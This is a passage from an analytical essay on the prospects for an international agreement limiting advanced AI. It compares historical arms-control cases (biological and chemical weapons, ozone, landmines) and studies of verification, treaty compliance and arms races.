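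The absence of nuclear war is also poor evidence that governments manage such dangers well. Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?* observes that nobody knows why thermonuclear war has never happened. If the risk had been 1 per cent every year since 1945, the world would still have had about a 45 per cent chance of avoiding nuclear war for eighty years. At 0.1 per cent a year, the chance would have been about 92 per cent. The historical record fits either figure, so governments cannot tell from it whether nuclear deterrence has been safe or whether war was avoided by luck.

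## Case studies of biological weapons, chemical weapons and the ozone layer

The nuclear powers bargained over how many weapons to keep, but governments agreed to give up biological weapons, chemical weapons and the gases that destroy the ozone layer. These more ambitious agreements had very different results. The Soviet Union secretly violated the biological weapons ban on an enormous scale. Inspectors oversaw the destruction of every declared stockpile of chemical weapons, but Syria's government still gassed its own people. The ozone agreement has almost eliminated the gases it covers.

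### Biological weapons: a promise without inspectors

By the late 1960s the US Army had seven biological agents and toxins ready for use, including anthrax and botulinum toxin, and had loaded them into bomblets and spray tanks. According to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology, the programme had only just reached fruition, after 25 years, when President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969. That he didn't need the weapons is therefore a better realist explanation than that they didn't work. The United States could already threaten nuclear retaliation, and a cheap weapon of mass destruction would be worth more to poor countries than to rich ones.

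The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans members from developing, making or keeping biological weapons. It has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the suspect may have a veto.

The Soviet Union helped to negotiate the convention and, at about the same time, decided to build a much larger weapons programme. According to *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, nearly 50 institutes and factories worked on it under civilian cover, in addition to five military sites. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed infected meat, and nobody had the right to inspect the plant. Outsiders learned the programme's full size only after senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992.

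*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) gives six reasons for the decision. The country had an older programme to build on and a civilian biotechnology industry that could conceal the work. Its generals wanted to match any new Western technology, and they worried about war with the United States and China. They also expected to keep the work secret. The sixth reason, which had little to do with war, was that Soviet biology had fallen behind and the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, who advised the Politburo, wanted money for genetic engineering. He reportedly said that the party leadership would pay nothing for ten new medicines but would fully support one weapon.

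Nixon's renunciation did not reassure Moscow. Journalists watched the United States destroy its stocks, and in August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured some of the former weapons laboratories but complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB told Soviet scientists that the American programme was continuing. Milton Leitenberg and Zilinskas, whose history of the Soviet programme is covered in *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012), think this false belief may have caused a massive expansion of Soviet anthrax production. If so, a security dilemma continued after the United States disarmed because the Soviet Union couldn't be sure that it had.

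But Zilinskas also thinks that senior intelligence officers must have known the truth. He argues that part of the attraction was surprise, since no enemy could prepare for weapons it had never heard of. Fear and opportunism probably both contributed to the programme, but the documents that might show how much each mattered are still secret. Inspections would have helped in either case, because they could have calmed the fear and would have made surprise harder to achieve.

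President Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, and Russia promised American and British experts access to its military laboratories, but the laboratories stayed closed. Under Vladimir Putin, Russia went back to denying that an offensive programme had ever existed.

The U.S. State Department (2025) counted 186 members of the convention at the end of 2024. It accuses two of them, Russia and North Korea, of having offensive programmes and has concerns about China and Iran. About twenty years earlier it had named six countries, according to the Arms Control Association. These are one government's accusations, and without inspections, undetected programmes could exist. Still, no government now defends having biological weapons, and most seem not to want them. But the unverified promise failed with the state that saw the most to gain by breaking it. That is discouraging for a ban on superintelligence,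 because the states most able to build it also have the most to gain.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent more than six years negotiating an inspection protocol, until the United States rejected the draft in July 2001. American officials argued that inspectors would miss cheats while exposing the secrets of drug companies and biodefence research. That September, the New York Times reported that American defence researchers had secretly built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb. The work may have been legal, but an inspector could easily have mistaken it for a weapons project. The U.S. State Department similarly finds it hard to tell Iran's permitted medical and defensive research from forbidden work.

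The members have been trying again since 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the convention. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that by late August delegates had settled or nearly settled 93.5 per cent of the group's draft report. They have five days left, from 7 to 11 December 2026. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes a continuing dispute in which some states want easier access to biological technology and others insist on their right to refuse exports. Even a successful session would not create an inspectorate, since much of the text on verification concerns possible topics for later talks.

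In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Daley compares biotechnology with AI. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents, and analysts generally consider biotechnology's peaceful and military uses hard to tell apart. A large computing cluster is easier to find, but an inspector who checks a training run there could learn how quickly the country can mobilise its computers. Daley worries most that better monitoring tools could make agreement harder. If AI can infer more secrets from the same data, a government will release less data, its rival will be less sure of its compliance, and domestic opponents of the agreement will demand more intrusive checks. He proposes that both sides test monitoring methods together, before either commits to a position, to find out what the methods detect and what secrets they reveal.

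### Chemical weapons: useless, frightening or shameful?

Governments banned gas shells at the Hague conference of 1899, before anyone had made one. Price and Tannenwald explain in *Norms and Deterrence* that delegates accepted the ban largely because they thought it unimportant. Germany avoided the ban in 1915 by releasing chlorine from cylinders instead of shells, and both sides then used gas on a huge scale.

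After the First World War, the chemical industry and the military's gas departments exaggerated the danger of future attacks, hoping to win tariffs and protect their budgets. This frightened people so much that more of them demanded a ban. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through a ban against the advice of an expert subcommittee, which wanted to treat gas like any other weapon. The Washington treaty never took effect, but negotiators reused its wording in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibits the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but allows states to own them. On this account, the taboo owes a lot to luck. It also suggests that AI companies that advertise the dangers of their products may get stricter rules than they want.

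In the Second World War, neither Germany nor the Western Allies used gas on the battlefield. Price and Tannenwald find that historians largely agree on three reasons: fear of retaliation, moral and legal objections, and armies that were unprepared for gas warfare. Comparing several wars helps to distinguish between these explanations.

| War | Could the target retaliate with gas? | Did the attacker use gas? |
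|---|---|---|
| Germany against the Allies, 1915 | Yes, within months | Yes |
| Italy against Ethiopia, 1935–36 | No | Yes |
| Germany and Britain, 1939–45 | Yes | No |
| United States against Japan, 1941–45 | Hardly | No |
| Iraq against Iran, 1980s | Hardly | Yes |
| Syria's government against rebel areas, from 2013 | No | Yes |

Fear of retaliation explains four of the six cases and fits what leaders said in private. In July 1944 Churchill dismissed moral objections and asked his military chiefs to consider gassing German cities. They advised against it on practical grounds. Germany had nerve agents that the Allies lacked, but its experts told Hitler that the Allies probably had them too. Nazi leaders can't have found gas too horrible to use, since they murdered millions of people with it in the death camps.

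The American war against Japan is the best evidence for a norm against using gas. Gas would have been very effective against soldiers in caves and tunnels on the Pacific islands, and Japan could have done little to retaliate, but the United States did not use it. President Roosevelt had promised in 1943 that the United States would not use gas first. But the restraint may have depended on him, because General George Marshall raised the idea of using gas in May 1945, a few weeks after Roosevelt's death.

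The argument that chemical weapons are useless is the weakest. Armed forces have often judged gas worth having, and Iraq used it for years, even though masks and suits protect soldiers better against gas than against most modern weapons. Price and Tannenwald add that lack of preparation needs explaining too. Legal and moral opposition had kept gas out of ordinary training and planning between the wars, so commanders had little means of using it when war came. Price and Tannenwald also argue that leaders accepted retaliation with firebombs but especially dreaded retaliation with gas because politicians had already marked it as a weapon that civilised states did not use.

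This idea of civilisation also limited whom the norm protected. Italy justified its attacks by claiming that Ethiopia had shown itself unworthy of the rank of a civilised nation. In 1988 the Iraqi foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, told critics that they lived on "a civilized continent", as though the rule applied only there. Yet Iraq did not admit using gas until the last year of the war, and even then it said that it supported the general prohibition. In the 1920s, by contrast, an American senator had openly defended gas as more humane than bayonets and shrapnel. The change in what governments were willing to argue in public suggests that the norm had strengthened, even though states still broke it.

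The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 went further by banning possession. By then the superpowers had less use for the weapons. Zilinskas quotes a senior Soviet strategist, General Andrian Danilevich, who said chemical weapons had lost their significance once nuclear weapons existed and that the Soviet Union kept them only to retaliate. Harold Brown, the US defence secretary in the late 1970s, believed the Soviet Union was likely to use them, partly because Soviet deception had worked.

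Every member of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons must declare its relevant chemicals and plants to the organisation each year, according to the organisation's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026). Inspectors then visit, and they had made more than 500 inspections in China by 2024, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance*. By July 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes.

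Russia offers a rough test of what inspections add. It destroyed about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which provides for inspections, while its military biological laboratories stayed closed to outsiders under the Biological Weapons Convention, which does not. Inspections may not explain the whole difference, because Russia no longer wanted most of its chemical arsenal and had foreign help to destroy it. Inspections also didn't catch everything. In 2018 Russian agents used Novichok, a nerve agent Russia had never declared, to poison the former spy Sergei Skripal in England.

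The quantities involved help explain why governments accepted inspections for chemical weapons but not for biological weapons. A military arsenal of gas weighs thousands of tonnes, while a biological weapon can be grown from a single vial. A large AI training run is more like the gas because it needs a big industrial site, but a finished model is more like the vial because it is easy to copy.

Syria's use of chemical weapons then severely strained the ban. In August 2013 government forces fired sarin, a nerve agent, into Ghouta, outside Damascus, killing hundreds of people. The United States threatened air strikes, and under a deal with Russia, Syria joined the convention and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but it had not declared everything. Its forces later dropped chlorine, and in 2017 they used sarin again at Khan Shaykhun. Russia used its Security Council veto to end the UN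 investigation into who was responsible.

Soon after the Ghouta attack, Richard Price argued in *Taboo or Not Taboo* (2013) that it had strengthened the taboo against chemical weapons. He noted that both sides in Syria denied using them and that the attack caused a widespread outcry. E-International Relations' *Syria and the Future of the Chemical Weapon Taboo* gives reasons for doubt, including the cancelled strikes and the small chance that anyone would face trial. Later events support the doubts about compliance. In 2022 the United States accused Iran, Myanmar, Russia and Syria of failing to uphold the Chemical Weapons Convention (Rosa Hernández and Quinn, *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*, 2022).

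Price still has a good point that governments react differently to chemical weapons. By August 2013 the Syrian war had killed about 100,000 people, mostly with bullets, shells and bombs, without bringing American strikes on the government. A gas attack that killed far fewer people nearly brought them. Power and material interests don't easily explain that difference. The norm made the world treat chemical weapons as special, which made using them riskier, but it did not deter a government fighting for its survival.

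### The ozone layer: a danger that was cheap to remove

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that companies once used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs were reaching the upper atmosphere and releasing chlorine, which breaks down the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet radiation. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Researchers had not yet established its cause when 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987.

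The Montreal Protocol at first required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1999. In 1990 its members agreed on a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline forward to 1996. Poorer countries had until 2010. Every state in the United Nations has joined, and together they have eliminated nearly 99 per cent of the substances covered. Scientists writing for the UN in 2023 expected the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition by about 2066 over Antarctica and by 2040 over most of the world.

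The Montreal Protocol succeeded partly because it was well designed. Members can tighten the limit on a listed gas by a two-thirds majority, and the new limit binds all members without another round of ratification. A limit on AI training would need a similar procedure to keep up with better algorithms. The protocol also banned trade in CFCs with countries outside it, so companies could not escape the rules by moving factories abroad, and each new member left the remaining outsiders with fewer customers. China and India refused to join until rich countries agreed in 1990 to set up a fund for poorer ones, which has since paid out about $4 billion.

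Industry's position changed too. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had opposed regulation but backed international limits in 1986. It expected to sell substitutes, which cost more and had no market while CFCs remained legal. Some of the substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 the treaty's members had to agree to cut those too.

But the basic agreement was unusually easy to reach. The economist Scott Barrett cites American government estimates from the late 1980s that the cuts would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly from fewer deaths from skin cancer. If the United States had acted alone, it would still have gained about $1.4 trillion. This matches the case in the simplified AI race where a state does best to hold back whatever its rival does. The trade measures and the fund mattered because they brought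 in countries for which the cuts were less favourable.

Cheating was also easy to notice because CFCs mix into the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. A year later other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions soon fell. Scientists discovered the problem without inspecting factories, but only about six years after it began. That delay was tolerable for the ozone layer, but a secret project to build superintelligence might finish in less time.

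| Feature of the ozone case | Does AI share it? |
|---|---|
| A few companies made most of the gases | Yes for advanced chips, less so for models |
| Instruments could measure the damage | No, since nobody has yet observed a catastrophic loss of control |
| Substitutes did nearly the same job | Partly, since specialised AI could replace some uses of more general systems |
| Staying outside cost a country trade | It could, if the main chip suppliers took part |
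| Rich countries paid poorer ones to comply | They could offer access to safe AI |
| Making the gases gave no military advantage | No |

The last row of the table matters most. The United States could let China keep making CFCs for another ten years because this did not reduce American security. The ozone case is good evidence that trade measures and shared benefits could bring most countries into an AI agreement, but it offers almost no evidence on how to persuade a leading military power to stop developing advanced AI.

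### Blinding lasers and landmines

Campaigners against autonomous weapons often cite the ban on blinding lasers, which governments agreed in October 1995 before any army had deployed such weapons widely. The Red Cross had campaigned for it with vivid accounts of what blindness would mean for a soldier. The United States had been developing such lasers but dropped its opposition that year, and all five permanent members of the Security Council have since joined. They gave up little, because the ban covers only weapons designed to blind people permanently, and armed forces kept the lasers they use to guide bombs and measure distances.

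The landmine treaty of 1997 went ahead without the United States, Russia or China. It has more than 160 members, which have destroyed over 50 million stockpiled mines, and legal trade in mines has almost stopped. The norm against mines also affected the United States, which restricted its own use of them for years without joining. But Russia has laid vast minefields in Ukraine, and the United States began sending mines to Ukraine in 2024. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, then left the treaty.

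A norm can therefore save many lives without the great powers' support, though a partial ban on superintelligence would do much less good. The departures weaken the constructivist case, because these five democracies had accepted the norm, some for two decades, and changed their minds when they felt threatened.

### The selection problem

Governments gave up all these technologies when they had limited value or could be replaced. Nixon still had nuclear weapons when he renounced biological ones, refrigerator makers could replace CFCs with other gases, and armies that gave up blinding lasers could still use lasers for other purposes. Countries that thought they needed landmines stayed out of the treaty banning them or left it. These successes don't show that states would renounce a technology they expected to transform their economies and armed forces. The Soviet biological weapons programme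 may be the closest parallel, because a great power thought a banned technology could give it an important advantage and cheated to get it.

Constructivists can answer that a technology's value is not fixed. Gas was less useful in 1939 than it might have been because the stigma had discouraged armies from preparing to use it. This supports their advice to act early, but the problem remains because governments and investors already value AI far more than anyone valued gas between the wars.

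| Premise | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons | Ozone layer | Lasers and landmines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A lead gives a decisive advantage | Untested, since the Soviet Union never used its secret lead in a war | Evidence against: Germany did not exploit its lead in nerve agents | No evidence, because no state gained military power from CFCs | No evidence, because neither weapon could decide a major war |
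| 2. Governments fear a shared catastrophe | Weak: Moscow also saw an opportunity | Weak: leaders feared retaliation more than a common disaster | Strong: every country faced measurable harm | None: the harm fell on individuals |
| 3. States can verify limits without exposing secrets | Evidence against: talks on inspection failed over this | Strong for large stockpiles, weak for small hidden ones | Strong: air samples revealed cheating | Little evidence, because neither treaty has routine inspections |
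| 4. Norms change what states want | Moderate: most states comply, but the Soviet Union did not | Moderate: states hide or deny use, but some still use gas | Weak: self-interest explains most of the result | Moderate: many states gave up mines, but five left when threatened |
| 5. There is time for institutions or norms | Evidence against: no inspectorate after 54 years | Evidence against: 98 years from the first ban to the first inspections | Some support: 13 years from the first warning to a treaty | Some support: campaigns won treaties within about a decade |

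## Comparisons across many technologies and treaties

Historians write more about treaties governments signed than about weapons nobody managed to limit, so famous cases can be misleading. Some political scientists have instead compared whole sets of weapons, treaties or military disputes. Their work mainly concerns premise 3, that states can verify limits without exposing secrets. None of these sets includes a technology that could pursue goals its makers did not intend.

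### Twenty-four technologies and the dead zone

Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) examines how the overlap between military and civilian technology affects arms control. They tried to list every technology that states have used to arm themselves since the industrial revolution began, and arrived at 24, from machine guns to cyber weapons. Almost all have civilian counterparts.

They scored each technology on two scales. Distinguishability depends on whether the military and civilian versions look different, come from different production processes and operate in different places, and on how quickly someone could convert one into the other. Integration depends on how many jobs the technology does in the armed forces and the economy, and on how cheap it is to make more. Warships are easy to tell from cargo ships, but both belong to a huge maritime industry. Nuclear technology is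 the opposite. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, but the technology has few other uses.

Inspectors must look closely when the military and civilian versions of a technology are hard to tell apart. If the technology is also widely used, close inspection reveals secrets unrelated to the agreement. Vaynman and Volpe therefore expected arms control to fail when both conditions hold, which they call the dead zone. Five of the 24 technologies they studied changed category as the technologies developed, so a tally of the results has 29 episodes.

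| Military and civilian versions | Range of uses | Episodes | Episodes with an agreement | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Narrow | 2 | 2 | Long-range missiles since 1970 |
| Easy to tell apart | Wide | 16 | 16, including 3 where victors disarmed a defeated country | Warships, aircraft, artillery |
| Hard to tell apart | Narrow | 6 | 3 | Nuclear and chemical weapons |
| Hard to tell apart (the dead zone) | Wide | 5 | 1 | Cyber weapons, drones since 2006 |

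The one agreement in the dead zone is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors.

Anti-satellite weapons show how a technology can enter the dead zone. In the 1960s, American intelligence agencies were confident that they could tell a Soviet scientific satellite from an orbiting weapon, and in 1967 the superpowers agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit without providing for inspections. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for a ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The United States refused but struggled to find a way to prove that the shuttle was not a weapon. In 1984, the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could create "an unacceptable risk" by disclosing American secrets.

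Three rounds of talks between the United States and the Soviet Union on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. During the same years the two governments signed the SALT II treaty on long-range missiles and the INF Treaty, so hostility between them can't fully explain the failure. This comparison is more persuasive than the overall tally because it looks at the same two governments across different technologies.

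The tally has weaknesses. Vaynman and Volpe devised the theory, scored the technologies and judged the results themselves, and they found strong support in 23 episodes and evidence against their theory in none. They give chemical technology and modern biotechnology the same scores, with military and civilian versions that are hard to tell apart, narrow military uses and wide civilian ones, but they put only biotechnology in the dead zone. If chemical technology belonged there too, the dead zone would include the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has intrusive inspections. The tally also records whether states signed an agreement, but not whether they kept it.

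The study mostly supports liberal institutionalists, who see information problems as a central obstacle to cooperation. But Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone because its military and civilian uses are so entangled, and they expect efforts to control it to face "insurmountable challenges". They suggest regulating what states do with AI instead of what they possess, but admit that other states could then respond only after the damage was done. Responding that late might be tolerable for cyberattacks, but not for an irreversible loss of control over AI.

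The 24 technologies are all weapons or the vehicles that carry them, so the list leaves out AI, engines, electricity and computer chips. In an online appendix, Vaynman and Volpe score semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and highly integrated. They don't count the lack of treaties on such technologies as support for their theory, because states had little to gain from limiting them. Governments that feared losing control of AI would have much more to gain, so the past lack of treaties on computers is weak evidence about whether they could agree to limit AI.

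### How inspections can make a state less safe

The idea of the dead zone builds on an earlier argument in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019). Arms races are expensive, and a state could prove that it was not cheating by letting inspectors go wherever they liked. Coe and Vaynman argue that states seldom agree to this because inspectors who see enough to reassure one side may also see enough to help it attack the other.

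Their model has one state that could arm in secret and another that monitors it. Suppose secret arming lowers the first state's payoff by 1 and has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding before the rival reacts. Compared with being punished, success is worth 60 more to the first state and keeping the deal is worth 10 more. Ignoring the discount for delay, cheating brings an expected gain of 0.1 × 60 − 1, or 5. But the state loses the deal if its attempt either succeeds or is detected. If *p* is the chance of detecting an attempt that has not yet succeeded, the expected loss is 10 × (0.1 + 0.9*p*). The state will comply if *p* is at least about 44 per cent.

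But the inspected state can safely reveal only so much. If inspections that catch 30 per cent of cheating already expose enough to make an attack attractive, no deal is possible. If an attack becomes attractive only at 60 per cent, inspections that catch between 44 and 60 per cent of cheating will work.

Coe and Vaynman's starkest example is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The CIA had infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact people plotting a coup. The office that concealed the weapons programmes was also responsible for Saddam Hussein's personal security, so inspecting it would have helped his enemies. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons, which contributed to the 2003 invasion.

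Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count, but not armies or air forces. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would reveal what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections of missile sites, then realised it couldn't accept them on its own territory. The INF Treaty became possible when negotiators settled for narrower access, including a sensor at one Soviet factory that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones.

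Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. But they chose the settings for their variety, and states negotiated in all of them. Weisiger (2024) points out in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that adversaries need a reason to negotiate before verification matters. Coe and Vaynman's study therefore can't show how often arms control failed because one side preferred to race. Their findings support both realists, who expect states to exploit what they learn, and institutionalists, who think better inspections can reduce the danger.

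Vaynman's two studies also explain the superpowers' 1972 agreement on missile launchers differently. Coe and Vaynman credit satellites for its success after a similar proposal had failed in 1964. Vaynman and Volpe put more weight on missiles having come to look different from space rockets, and cite a 1971 American intelligence estimate that described the differences. Governments that want an AI agreement should invest in better sensors if satellites mattered more, or make dangerous AI work look different from other computing if the visible differences did.

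### Would a limit on training clusters escape the dead zone?

Daley thinks large clusters of advanced chips are harder to see and count than missile silos but easier than biological weapons. He considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a certain size and allow monitors to check it. Each side would get warning of the other's progress but could continue its own. Daley thinks even this modest agreement requires both sides to doubt that a lead would last, because the leading country would lose by giving warning if it expected a permanent advantage. Premise 1, that a lead is decisive, therefore matters even for a treaty that sets no limits on training.

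The table applies Vaynman and Volpe's criteria to two things that an AI agreement might restrict.

| Criterion | AI software | The largest training clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Do military and civilian versions look different? | No | No, although their size is visible |
| Do they come from different production processes? | Mostly not | No, since they use the same chips |
| Do they operate in different places? | Often not | They could, if governments required it |
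| How long does conversion take? | Often very little time | Almost none, since the same chips can change jobs |
| How widely do people use them? | Almost everywhere | Only a few organisations own one |
| How much does another one cost? | Almost nothing to copy | Billions of dollars |

Clusters do better on the last two criteria but still fail most of the tests of distinguishability. A limit on the size of training runs would avoid this problem if it applied to everyone, because inspectors would only have to tell large runs from small ones. Similarly, Coe and Vaynman mention in a footnote that the interwar powers could have banned all mechanised vehicles, civilian and military. This would have made cheating easier to detect but might have harmed their economies too much. A limit on the largest training runs would not affect most present uses of AI, but it would forbid the more capable systems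 that companies and armed forces most want.

Monitoring would still put secrets at risk. Daley wants the inspected country to be able to check what monitors collect, keep and pass on. Researchers have reduced leaks of this kind in six narrow tasks, but not in a whole system facing a hostile government. Keeping large training runs away from intelligence and military computing would help, since Coe and Vaynman find that inspections are most dangerous where a site holds other secrets. Monitoring computers has a small precedent. In the late 1980s the United States let India buy a Cray supercomputer for weather forecasting on condition that outsiders could check how India used it. But India was a buyer with little bargaining power, not a rival superpower.

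Domestic politics could also prevent an agreement. Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, which shows that measurements alone can't settle how much doubt a government should accept. Opponents of a complete nuclear test ban warned that a cheating country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. The effect was real, but supporters replied that it would be difficult to dig such a cavity in secret. Opponents of an AI treaty could likewise treat every imaginable evasion as a reason to reject it. Coe and Vaynman think domestic quarrels matter mainly because the risk to secrets is usually severe. Gallagher's history suggests that opponents could sometimes block an agreement even if that risk were modest.

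A limit on the largest training runs could probably escape the dead zone if it covered all users and governments kept training separate from secret work. It would then resemble agreements on nuclear and chemical technology, which are possible but require intrusive inspections. Limits on AI software, or on running finished models, would stay in the dead zone. A limit on training might also stay out of the dead zone only temporarily. Space technology and drones moved into it as their uses multiplied, and the same could happen to AI training if better algorithms made dangerous work possible on smaller, more ordinary clusters.

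### Do treaties change what states do?

Chayes and Chayes (1993) assume in *On Compliance* that states tend to keep their treaties. Officials follow established rules because reconsidering every obligation takes time. Governments also sign only treaties they accept, and long negotiations can change what they think their interests are, a point that supports constructivism. On this view, most violations come from vague wording, a lack of money or skill, or changed circumstances, so help and discussion work better than punishment.

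But Chayes and Chayes don't claim to have measured compliance, and they doubt that anyone could. They ask how a researcher should weigh Iraq's invasions of Iran and Kuwait against its respect for its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, argue that even excellent compliance would prove little about cooperation, because states may keep their treaties only when the treaties require little of them. Their analogy is a school orchestra that rehearses much less but makes no more mistakes because it now plays easier music, which doesn't show that rehearsals are unnecessary. They call a treaty deep if it makes states depart a long way from what they would have done without it.

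In one trade model, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent. To sustain a 5 per cent cut, each must threaten to suspend cooperation for two periods if the other cheats. Larger cuts need longer suspensions, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty. Even a threat to end cooperation for ever can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

"Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?" argues that most American arms control agreements since 1945 appear shallow. SALT II, for example, would have let each side's nuclear weapons increase by 50 to 70 per cent. The paper also suggests that the Montreal Protocol mostly recorded cuts that CFC producers were already willing to make. World trade rules became more demanding in the 1990s, as penalties became easier to impose. The INF Treaty and the later START agreement are harder to reconcile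 with the paper's argument that deeper cooperation needs stronger enforcement, because they made deep cuts without formal punishments. The paper responds that the Soviet Union was changing so much that it might have cut its forces anyway.

The Washington Naval Treaty required more of states, and they broke it more often. Japan's cruiser *Atago* was 20 per cent larger than announced. Coe and Vaynman nevertheless count the treaty as a success for monitoring by spies. Both can be true, because spies would notice an extra battleship but might miss some extra tonnage on a cruiser. A similar margin of undetected cheating on an AI agreement would matter little if progress were gradual, but it could be dangerous if a slightly larger training run produced a much more capable system.

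Governments also sign treaties for different reasons. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes disarmament, stability and advantage, and shows that the Nixon administration pursued more than one of these purposes in the ABM Treaty. A state that signs to gain an advantage may comply fully without giving up anything it wanted.

For AI, Downs and colleagues have the stronger argument. A ban on superintelligence would be very deep because it would require the leading states to give up something their companies are spending enormous sums to build. That states have complied with shallower treaties gives little reason to expect them to comply with such a ban. This supports the realist view, and also that of institutionalists who emphasise penalties. But Downs and colleagues have few deep treaties to study, and nobody can observe what states would have done without those treaties.

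The largest review of treaty effects is *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), by Hoffman, Baral and colleagues. They searched 11 databases and screened 24,096 records, according to Hoffman's account for Democracy Without Borders. They found 224 studies that measured treaties' effects and combined the results of the 82 higher-quality ones. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, shipping and security mostly did not.

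Treaties with enforcement mechanisms were another exception. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman therefore recommend adding enforcement to treaties in the fields that did badly. This fits the institutionalist view that penalties and repeated dealings matter, and it supports AI proposals to cut violators off from chips or markets. But states may accept penalties mainly where they already intend to comply. If so, adding penalties to a treaty they dislike might only stop them from signing.

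Constructivism also has some support. *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access*, a commentary on vaccine agreements, reports that Hoffman and colleagues attribute the success of treaties to socialisation and norms rather than to long-term legal processes alone.

The review covers only treaties whose effects someone had tried to measure, a tiny share of the more than 250,000 in existence. A change in trade is easier to measure than a war that did not happen, so the method suits trade treaties better than security ones. Causation is also hard to establish. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* reported the finding that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child probably increased child labour, but nearly every country has joined that convention, so there are almost no non-members for comparison. The review gives good reason to doubt that a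 signature alone changes much, but it is weaker evidence about a well-monitored agreement between two nuclear powers.

### Do arms races lead to war?

People who argue against an AI race often assume that arms races make war more likely. Michael Wallace tested this in 1979 using 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965. Of the 28 disputes that occurred during an arms race, 23 became wars (82 per cent), compared with 3 of the other 71 (4 per cent).

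Critics objected that Wallace had split each world war into many separate wars between pairs of countries, so a few events produced most of the result. In 1983 Paul Diehl counted the wars differently and used another measure of arming. He found that only a quarter of the disputes that followed a military build-up on both sides became wars, and that about three-quarters of the wars began without such a build-up.

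In 1997 and in later work, Susan Sample found that military build-ups on both sides did make great-power disputes more likely to become wars, even after allowing for other causes, but that this link largely disappeared after 1945. Nuclear weapons are one plausible reason, which would support Fearon's view that nuclear deterrence keeps rivals cautious, although the period includes few pairs of nuclear powers.

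These studies began with disputes, so they could not count arms races that prevented a dispute from starting. Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison avoided this problem in 2005 by studying long-standing rivals from 1816 to 1993, whether or not they were in a dispute. They counted an arms race when both rivals increased military spending or personnel by at least 8 per cent a year for three years. Rivals in an arms race were more likely to have disputes and to go to war, which is evidence against the idea that arming reliably deters an enemy.

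None of this proves that arms races cause wars, because states also arm when they expect to fight. Suppose 20 of 100 pairs of rivals are bitter enemies who always race and have a 50 per cent chance of war, while the other 80 never race and have a 5 per cent chance. The racing pairs will fight ten times as often, even if their weapons make no difference. Comparing rivals only with other rivals reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since some rivals are more hostile than others.

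Defensive realists can cite these results as support for the security dilemma, while offensive realists can reply that the arming was a sensible response to danger. The studies identify arms races by numbers of soldiers and military budgets, but companies pay for most AI development, so an AI race could be far advanced before it met this definition. The statistics are therefore modest evidence that an AI race would raise the risk of war, and they give no estimate of how much.

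## Surveys, survey experiments and wargames

Statistics on past arms races show what states did, but not what their citizens would have accepted or how leaders might have chosen in other circumstances. Researchers use surveys and wargames to study those questions. In a survey experiment, they give randomly assigned groups versions of a story that differ in one detail, so any difference in the answers beyond chance comes from that detail. In a wargame, people play governments or their advisers in an invented crisis. The results bear mostly on premise 4, that norms and shared descriptions change what states want, and on premise 2, that governments believe losing control of AI would ruin the winner too.

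### Would the public accept nuclear use?

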